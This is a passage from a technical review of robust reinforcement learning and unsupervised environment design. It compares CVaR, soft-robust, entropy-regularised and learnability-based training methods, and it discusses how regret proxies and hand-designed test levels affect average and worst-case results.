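Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied CVaR to neural network policies for simulated robots. In their hopper task, torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia vary between levels. Each training iteration has three steps:

1. The system draws 240 levels from a fixed distribution and runs the agent once on each.
2. It ranks the 240 episodes by return and keeps the worst fraction α.
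3. It updates the policy using only those episodes.

A small α at the start made learning unstable. The researchers suspected that training mainly on failures kept the agent from finding good behaviour. They therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 iterations and on the worst fraction for the next 100. The table gives returns over a grid of test levels. The last row is for a policy trained on a single level with average parameters.

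| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (all episodes) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 | 3604 |
| α = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 | 3567 |
| α = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 | 3483 |
| α = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 | 3396 |
| α = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 | 3083 |
| One average level | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 | 3272 |

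Training on the worst tenth of episodes instead of all of them lowered mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Halving α from there lowered mean return by another 174 points and also lowered the 10th percentile, while the 5th percentile hardly changed. One possible reason is that each update then used only 12 episodes. An α of 0.5 was worse than ordinary averaging on every measure in the table, so a small step towards the worst case may not help. The mean is taken over a test grid rather than the training distribution, so it only approximates the loss in average return as defined earlier.

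Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective in terms of each level's expected return, but their algorithm ranks single episodes, so bad luck on an easy level can also put an episode among the worst. The distinction matters for randomised policies. On the icy road, a method that ranked single episodes by regret would never pick the coin toss, and would switch directly from always driving fast to always driving slowly when α fell below 0.175.

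Because the method ranks levels by return, unsolvable levels can displace solvable ones, as they do with a return-minimising adversary. This problem does not arise with the hopper because it can move forward on every level tested.

### Averaging over a distribution with more bad cases

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, replace the worst case with an average over a fixed distribution ω of possible transition models p:

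$$\bar J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\omega}\left[J_p(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_p$ is the average reward per step under model p. The designer can make the agent more cautious by giving unfavourable models more weight. In the terms used here, this is average-case training with a deliberately pessimistic distribution.

In the icy road example, the designer would overstate the frequency of ice. The car would drive fast if the stated frequency were below 2/9 and slowly if it were above, so it would not adopt the minimax regret mixture of the two speeds. That mixture requires an adversary that responds to the agent.

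The method learns from a single averaged transition model. Derman and colleagues treat this as equivalent to averaging the returns of the separate models, but the two can differ when the true model stays the same throughout. Suppose a working machine has a fixed daily probability of breaking down, equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5 each day. The machine works on two thirds of days at the lower breakdown rate and 40% at the higher, or 53% on average. In the averaged model, it breaks down with probability 0.5 and works on 50% of days. This is equivalent to redrawing the breakdown rate every day, so the agent could never learn the rate from experience.

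The researchers compared the method with ordinary and worst-case training on a one-step choice between careers, a cart that balances a pole, and a pendulum. They drew five pole lengths around a nominal 0.3 for the cart and ten masses around a nominal 2 for the pendulum. In the career task, the soft-robust agent earned less than the ordinary agent under nominal conditions and more than the worst-case agent. On the cart, it outperformed the worst-case agent near the nominal length and the ordinary agent on longer poles. The researchers drew the weights in ω at random, and some draws made the agent more cautious than others. The pendulum results are less reliable because the researchers dealt with high variability by reporting each agent's best average over 200 episodes.

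### Regret with an entropy bonus

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, applied an entropy-based compromise to environment design and called it soft UED. Their adversary maximises regret plus T times the entropy of its distribution over levels. Entropy is higher the more evenly the distribution spreads its probability, so this term is meant to keep the adversary producing diverse levels instead of settling on one.

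Their level generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a level through a series of small corrections. The entropy objective suits such a model because its solution over a continuous level space satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta\ln Q(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\ln P_0(\theta)+\frac{1}{T}\nabla_\theta\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta),$$

where $P_0$ is the uniform distribution. A network trained on random levels supplies the first term. As *TRACED* describes the method, a second network that predicts returns supplies a regret estimate whose gradient guides the corrections. If the designer trained the generator on intended levels instead of uniform ones, the same formula would penalise departures from the intended distribution.

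The method aims to combine the strengths of two older approaches. In a presentation of the work, Chung describes generators trained by reinforcement learning as sample-efficient but unstable, and replay of random levels as stable but inefficient. The diffusion model generates suitable levels directly, so it doesn't need the episodes that level replay uses to evaluate random levels. How well it works depends on the return predictions, and the approach has no convergence guarantee.

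Later work has changed other parts of the system. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tries to give the generator more frequent feedback while it builds a level, and to improve regret estimates that miss challenging levels. CENIE, a 2024 method that *TRACED* uses for comparison, combines regret with a score for how unfamiliar a level's situations are to the agent. A novelty score, like an entropy bonus, spreads training over more levels but doesn't steer it towards the intended ones.

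### NCC and its convergence theorem

Monette and colleagues extend soft UED with NCC, short for nonconvex-concave optimisation. It has no level generator. The adversary holds a probability $y_i$ for each of N levels in a buffer, and the agent has network weights x. They play the game

$$\min_x\max_y\;\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i)+T\,H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\ln y_i.$$

Each iteration works as follows:

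1. The system draws training levels according to y and scores every level in the buffer.
2. The agent takes a small gradient step that raises its return on the training levels.
3. The adversary takes a larger gradient step towards high scores and high entropy, then adjusts y to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

The different step sizes, or learning rates, are meant to prevent cycles in which a car and its adversary keep reacting to each other's last move. The entropy term gives the adversary exactly one best response to each policy, and this response changes gradually as the policy does. If the adversary also learns much faster than the agent, it stays close to that response, so the agent can reduce its soft worst-case regret directly.

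The theorem assumes that the buffer is fixed and finite, that episodes have a maximum length, and that states and rewards are bounded. The policy must change smoothly with the network's weights and give every action some minimum probability. The adversary must also give every level a minimum probability, because the entropy term becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. With suitable learning rates and enough episodes per update, the method finds weights x\* for which

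$$\left\|\nabla_x\max_y f(x^*,y)\right\|<\varepsilon,$$

where f is the objective of the game. At this point, a small change in the weights can reduce the soft worst-case regret only slowly.

The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. It is also only local, so an untrained agent that almost never reaches any goal can have a gradient below ε before it has learned anything useful. With the other constants fixed, the bound on training time contains a term proportional to 1/T², so according to this bound, halving the entropy bonus can make convergence four times as slow.

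Even a perfect solution to the soft game would only approximate minimax regret. Entropy lies between 0 and ln N, so the best policy for the soft game has regret of at most V + T ln N on every level in the buffer. In the maze experiments with exact regret, N was 4,000 and T was 0.032, so T ln N is about 0.27. That is large when returns lie between 0 and 1, although the bound may be loose.

The practical version relaxes most of the assumptions because following them closely gave worse results. It uses a more elaborate learning algorithm and usually replaces low-scoring levels in the buffer. When levels were scored by regret in the mazes, the adversary's learning rate was only five times the agent's.

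In many experiments, the practical version also replaces regret with learnability. Since p(1 − p) applies only to success or failure, Monette and colleagues generalised it to

$$\text{score}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta\mid\mu,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on the level. The second factor is a bell curve centred on the mean return over the buffer, μ, and its variance σ² is the variance of the levels' mean returns. It reduces the score of levels where the agent does unusually well or badly. The theorem doesn't cover this score, because the adversary's gain is no longer the agent's loss. If the agent does well on most levels, the bell curve directs training away from the few where it fails, so the score isn't a compromise between average and worst-case regret.

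The researchers compared NCC with domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and a method that samples levels by learnability, using ten runs per method:

- **Minigrid mazes.** Besides its lead with exact regret on the hardest solvable mazes, NCC solved more of the held-out mazes with 60 walls.
- **XLand-Minigrid.** NCC had its largest advantage on these more varied grid tasks, but only with learnability. The listed entropy weight here was zero, which removes the property that the theorem relies on.
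- **Craftax.** In this complex survival game, NCC with generalised learnability outperformed prioritised level replay but did about as well as simply sampling levels by the same score.

Only the maze results that use regret as the score come close to testing the theory, and even there the practical method departs from it. In the other two environments, the choice of score may explain much of the improvement. NCC with learnability took about 30% longer than domain randomisation on XLand-Minigrid and 60% longer on Craftax.

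### What the entropy term pulls towards

The entropy of y equals ln N minus the relative entropy between y and the uniform distribution, so the reference distribution in NCC gives every level in the buffer an equal chance. A larger entropy bonus improves the average return only over that distribution.

If the buffer holds one dry road and one icy road, a uniform reference makes half the roads icy. With T = 1, the car drives fast 15% of the time, and its average return is 6.37 at the true rate of 5% ice. With T above 3.2, it always drives slowly and averages 5.9. The unsoftened minimax regret policy averages 6.59, so weakening the adversary lowers average return here.

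The problem disappears if the buffer is a large, fixed sample from the intended distribution. Craftax came close to this. Its random levels followed the same distribution as the test levels, and NCC worked better there with a fixed buffer. In the mazes, the buffer kept replacing low-scoring levels, so even an adversary that chose uniformly would have drawn from levels already selected for their scores. A designer who knows P could instead penalize the adversary for relative entropy from P.

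### Choosing the strength of protection

CVaR has the clearest link to what a designer knows. If no level will be more than 1/α times as common in use as under P, the agent's average regret in use can't exceed its $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. A designer who expects 5% ice and thinks 15% is the highest plausible rate would set α to 1/3. The car would then always drive fast, and its average regret would be at most 2.1 even at 15% ice. If 30% were plausible, α would be 1/6 and the car would use the minimax regret mixture.

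The choice of α also limits the loss in average return. Because regret is never negative, the best policy under CVaR has an average regret of at most 1/α times the lowest attainable. On the icy road, the lowest attainable average regret is 0.7, so with α at 1/3 the CVaR policy's average regret is at most 2.1.

The weight λ suits a designer who trusts P to describe most episodes but does not know what the rest will contain. If up to a tenth of future levels could come from anywhere in the level space, setting λ = 0.1 protects against the worst choice of that tenth.

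The price T is harder to interpret because it has the same units as return. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, T must also rise tenfold to leave the best policy unchanged, while λ and α can stay the same. For any distribution Q that the agent might meet,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)]\le T\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[e^{\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)/T}\right]+T\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

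On the icy road with T = 4, the first term is 2.41. If ice is twice as common as expected, the second term adds only 0.08, and the actual average regret would be 2.28.

Sometimes a designer knows how much average return is acceptable to lose but not which distributions are plausible. Someone willing to lose one point of average return in the icy-road example would let the car drive fast about 68% of the time, with a largest regret of about 9.5. The relative-entropy penalty gives this policy at T ≈ 4.8. No setting of λ or α makes it the unique optimum, but maximising average return while keeping the largest regret at or below 9.5 does. Similarly, the method of Andam and colleagues raises the weight on robustness when the worst-case return falls below a target. On a linear trade-off like this one, an adjustable weight would have to settle at the exact value where the policies tie, so training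 might swing between the two extreme policies.

In larger problems, the designer usually has to train several agents and compare them, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with the hopper. The best setting can also change during training. Rajeswaran and colleagues' method trains on all episodes first and then on the worst ones, and NCC on Craftax starts with a large entropy bonus that falls to about a tenth after a thousand iterations. Both let the agent learn from a broad range of levels before the adversary concentrates on a few.

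Better information about P can reduce the need for protection. Rajeswaran and colleagues also used data from the target robot to update the distribution of training levels. In a test where the target's mass and friction were far from the values likely under the initial distribution, five episodes on the target were enough to find a policy that kept the hopper moving without falling. Training from scratch on the target would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to match the policy they had after 11.

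## How average and worst-case scores moved in experiments

In the hopper experiment of Rajeswaran and colleagues, training on the worst tenth of episodes lowered mean return by 5%, so an agent can in practice give up some average return for better worst cases. Few studies of environment design measure both average and worst-case performance. Most report an average over a small set of hand-drawn test levels. Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on thousands of random levels and reported their success on all of them and on the worst ones.

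### A test on each agent's own worst levels

Their protocol applies conditional value at risk to success rates:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the α per cent of levels where it succeeded least often.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate.

Without the second run, bad luck would make the worst levels look worse than they are. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level and plays ten episodes on each. By chance, it will succeed six times or fewer on about 1.3% of the levels. Its average on the apparent worst 1% would be about 58%, but a second run on those levels would give about 90%. The second run's average can still be slightly too high, because the agent may have been lucky in the first run on some of its truly worst levels, which were then not selected.

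When α is 100, the result is the average success rate over the random levels. This is close to what domain randomisation trains for, except that the test leaves out unsolvable levels. It is the average the designer wants only if they expect the agent to face similar levels in use. Success rate also ignores how quickly the agent succeeds, but it correlated very strongly with return in the two tasks where the researchers compared them.

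### Better worst cases with similar averages

The main test bed was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal on a map 11 metres square. Walls can fill up to 60% of the map. The robot receives its own speed, the direction of the goal, and laser scanner measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. Rutherford and colleagues compared domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL with their own method, Sampling for Learnability, which trains on levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

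With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, though Sampling for Learnability's was slightly higher. It also did better on the worst levels for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, the standard maze task, it did significantly better on the worst levels and slightly better overall. In XLand-Minigrid, where each task has its own rules and goal, it outperformed domain randomisation and level replay on the worst tasks and in mean return.

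An agent can do better than another on its worst levels and slightly worse on the rest, yet have a similar average. An agent's average success rate is α times its success rate on the worst fraction α of levels, plus (1 − α) times its success rate on the rest. If one agent succeeds 30% of the time on its worst 1% of levels, another succeeds 70% of the time on its own worst 1%, and their averages are equal, then the second agent must do worse on its other levels, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Sampling for Learnability had slightly higher averages, which suggests that it did not lose even this much on its other levels.

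When Rutherford and colleagues made the levels easier by halving the maximum number of obstacles, the method kept a significant lead in JaxNav, and all the methods performed very similarly in Minigrid.

In these tasks, a single policy can probably solve nearly every solvable level. If so, the smallest achievable worst-case regret, measured by success, is close to zero, and improving the worst case hardly conflicts with improving the average. Ordinary training also left room for improvement, because the agent could already solve most random levels and learned little from them. A method that concentrates on the remaining levels can improve the worst cases without lowering average success. However, these experiments compare training methods only with each other, so they do not show how far any method fell short of the best attainable average.

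### What the regret scores measured

Level replay and ACCEL cannot compute regret without knowing the best return on each level, so they use proxies. Positive value loss (PVL) depends on how much better the agent does than it predicted. Let $\hat v(o_t)$ be the return that the agent predicts from its observation at step t. The surprise at step k is

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma\,\hat v(o_{k+1})-\hat v(o_k),$$

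and the score is

$$\text{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\kappa)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\right),$$

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives later surprises less weight. The other proxy, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, $R_{\max}$:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-\hat v(o_t)\right).$$

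Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, the two proxies for regret, can rank levels in the wrong order when the agent sees only part of a level. Suppose two solvable mazes are equally common and look alike at the start, and the agent always solves the first but never the second. Solving a maze gives a return of 1 and failing gives 0, so the agent predicts 0.5 at the start of both. At the first step, both proxies give the first maze a positive score because the agent does better than predicted. For the second maze, positive value loss is 0 and maximum Monte Carlo is −0.5. Both proxies therefore rank the first maze higher, although its true regret is 0 and the second maze's is 1.

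To test whether this kind of error occurred in practice, Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 JaxNav levels on which the best agent trained with level replay and maximum Monte Carlo had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo scores did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already solved also scored highly. The researchers suspect that the agent's poor predictions of return caused these results.

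They also measured success on the levels that each method stored during training. The table gives averages over training for three runs. The random levels are those that Sampling for Learnability drew before selecting from them.

| Levels | Mean success | Median success | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Level replay with positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
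| Level replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Selected by Sampling for Learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The buffers of level replay and ACCEL contained mostly levels that the agent could already solve, and the agent could learn hardly more from them than from random levels. An adversary that maximised regret would instead store solvable levels on which the agent fails. Many experiments with "minimax regret" methods therefore tested something other than minimax regret, and their results, good or bad, may not be due to that objective.

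The older methods performed better when the researchers used learnability as the score, which supports their view that the proxies were the main weakness. Results from Monette and colleagues complicate that explanation. In Minigrid, where they could compute regret exactly, prioritised level replay did no better with exact regret than with maximum Monte Carlo. Their own method, NCC, did far better than the others on the worst Minigrid levels when it used exact regret, so the rule that turns scores into training levels also seems to matter.

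### An oracle and its weakness

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues also tested an objective much closer to regret. Their oracle, called Perfect Regret, ran the same procedure as Sampling for Learnability but scored each level by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its success rate. It drew only solvable levels. The best policy for a solvable level always succeeds, so 1 − p is the agent's regret if success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

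Only the oracle matched Sampling for Learnability on both the random levels (across the range of α) and a set of difficult hand-designed maps. This is better evidence for minimax regret than the results of the proxy-based methods, with no sign of a loss in average success.

The oracle performed poorly when the researchers let it draw unsolvable levels too. The agent's failure rate on an unsolvable level is always 1, the highest possible score, even though its regret is 0, so the oracle in effect became a return-minimising adversary.

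A designer who has no program to check whether levels are solvable can give a score of zero to every level that the agent has never solved. Rutherford and colleagues tried this with a score that approximated regret on the other levels. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. It also excludes solvable levels that the agent has not yet learned to solve, where the agent's regret is highest.

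### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability alternates between selecting levels and training on them:

1. The system draws a large number of random levels and runs the current agent on each of them without updating it.
2. It calculates the success rate p on each level and stores the levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For a fixed number of updates, the agent trains on a mixture of stored levels and new random ones.
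4. The system then discards the stored levels and selects a new set.

In single-robot JaxNav, the system drew 5,000 levels every 50 updates and kept the best 100. The extra episodes added little time because they ran in parallel and needed no policy updates. A run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust level replay.

The method does not directly optimise the worst case, because the score is zero on levels where the agent always fails. Its agents may do well on hard levels because they train on moderately difficult levels first, and harder ones become learnable as the agents improve.

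Leaving out levels that the agent always or never solved accounts for only part of the method's success. Choosing at random among the remaining levels did worse than choosing by the score p(1 − p), though it still outperformed level replay and ACCEL in JaxNav, and level replay in XLand-Minigrid. Moving the score's peak to a success rate of 0.6 worked best in JaxNav, while moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

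### Mixing selected and random levels

By default, Sampling for Learnability trains agents on half selected levels and half random ones. In the main experiments, only the Minigrid agents trained on this mixture, while the agents in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid trained on selected levels alone.

Rutherford and colleagues varied the mix of selected and random levels in two of the environments, with three runs per setting. In JaxNav, a higher share of selected levels seemed to work better. In Minigrid, an even mixture did slightly better than selected levels alone. Monette and colleagues report that methods which select levels by score tend to work best when the agent also trains on some random ones, but the JaxNav result is an exception.

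In theory, training on random levels can raise an agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium, but the actual increase may be much smaller than the bound Jiang and colleagues proved. Random levels may also help an agent that is still learning, because they let it practise skills that the selected levels don't cover. The method selects levels by learnability rather than regret, so training on a mix of selected and random levels is not equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of average and worst-case regret.

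Some systems reserve a fixed share of training for the intended task. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used a language model to write code for new training levels in the survival game Craftax. Their agent spent 20% of every update on the original game so that training would not drift away from it. Its mean return was 17% higher than that of the strongest baseline, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. Average return and performance on the hardest parts of the game rose together, although the researchers did not measure return on the worst share of levels.

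### Newer proxies for regret

*TRACED* adds a second term to positive value loss. A network learns to predict what happens after each of the agent's actions, and levels where it predicts badly get a higher score. A level also gets higher priority if other levels' scores fell after the agent trained on it.

The researchers compared TRACED with robust level replay and Sampling for Learnability in a multi-robot version of JaxNav, using Rutherford and colleagues' protocol. TRACED beat robust level replay on the worst levels at every α and on average success rate, and it roughly matched Sampling for Learnability on both measures. The comparison used three runs per method and about a fifth of the original training time, so the methods might differ more after full training.

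The theory behind the extra term is less convincing. It shows that one part of the error in positive value loss is at most a constant times the network's prediction error, but the final theorem assumes the error equals this upper limit. If a level contains something unpredictable that doesn't affect reward, such as a randomly flickering light, the prediction error is large but the agent's regret does not change. Adding the new term would then make the estimate worse.

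Maximised Negative Advantage, the proxy introduced in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, looks for levels where the agent's prospects get worse. For n steps from step t, it is based on

$$\hat G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\le m\le n}\hat R_t^{(m)}-\hat R_t^{(n)},\qquad \hat R_t^{(m)}=\sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k+\gamma^m\hat v(o_{t+m}).$$

Here $\hat R_t^{(m)}$ is the reward collected over m steps plus the return predicted from there on. If the agent's predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic, the highest of these values is a return that some policy can achieve. The full score averages the differences over values of n and over the whole episode.

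In the earlier example with two similar mazes, the agent's estimate in the maze it always fails drops from 0.5 to 0, so the difference is 0.5. In the other maze, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 and the difference is 0. The new proxy therefore ranks the mazes correctly. However, an unsolvable maze could get a high score if the agent's estimate for it is too high, so the method sets the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. In the example, this rule would remove the maze with the higher regret.

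The proxy improved both level replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. The researchers also combined it with DEGen, a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. In mazes with a locked door and a key, this combination outperformed all the other methods, including Sampling for Learnability, and its advantage grew with maze size. Training took about four times as long as with level replay or ACCEL.

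DEGen also changes the game between the agent and the adversary, because its generator builds the maze during the episode and can put the goal on the right after the agent turns left. This can make the worst case look worse than it would be in a fixed maze, as can an adversary that reacts to the car's speed on the icy road.

The main results for DEGen and the new proxy come from eight hand-designed mazes. In the version with keys, the agent had to unlock the door in every test maze, although few randomly generated mazes require this. The results show that the method helps on uncommon, difficult mazes, but not whether it changes the average score on ordinary ones.

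### Why hand-designed test levels are not enough

Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed test levels arbitrary. An average over such levels represents general performance only if the designer has chosen and weighted them to match how often they occur in use. It also doesn't measure the worst case, because researchers choose the levels in advance without knowing where a particular agent will fail. In Minigrid, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes but differed on the random levels where each did worst.

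The results in *TRACED* show how much the choice of mazes matters. The table gives success rates on three of the paper's twelve test mazes for agents trained with three methods, averaged over ten runs of 20,000 updates.

| Test maze | Domain randomisation | Robust level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen rooms | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Small corridor | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Second labyrinth | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
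| Average of all twelve | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

ACCEL did much worse than domain randomisation in the corridor and much better in the labyrinth. Both differences are more than three times their standard errors. A test set with more corridors and fewer labyrinths could therefore have ranked domain randomisation above ACCEL.

A random test set also has limits, because it can miss rare levels. If a kind of level occurs once in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Such a test would probably have missed the rarest mazes with cheese outside the corner. A designer who knows which rare levels matter can test them separately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, and weight the results by how often those levels are likely to occur.
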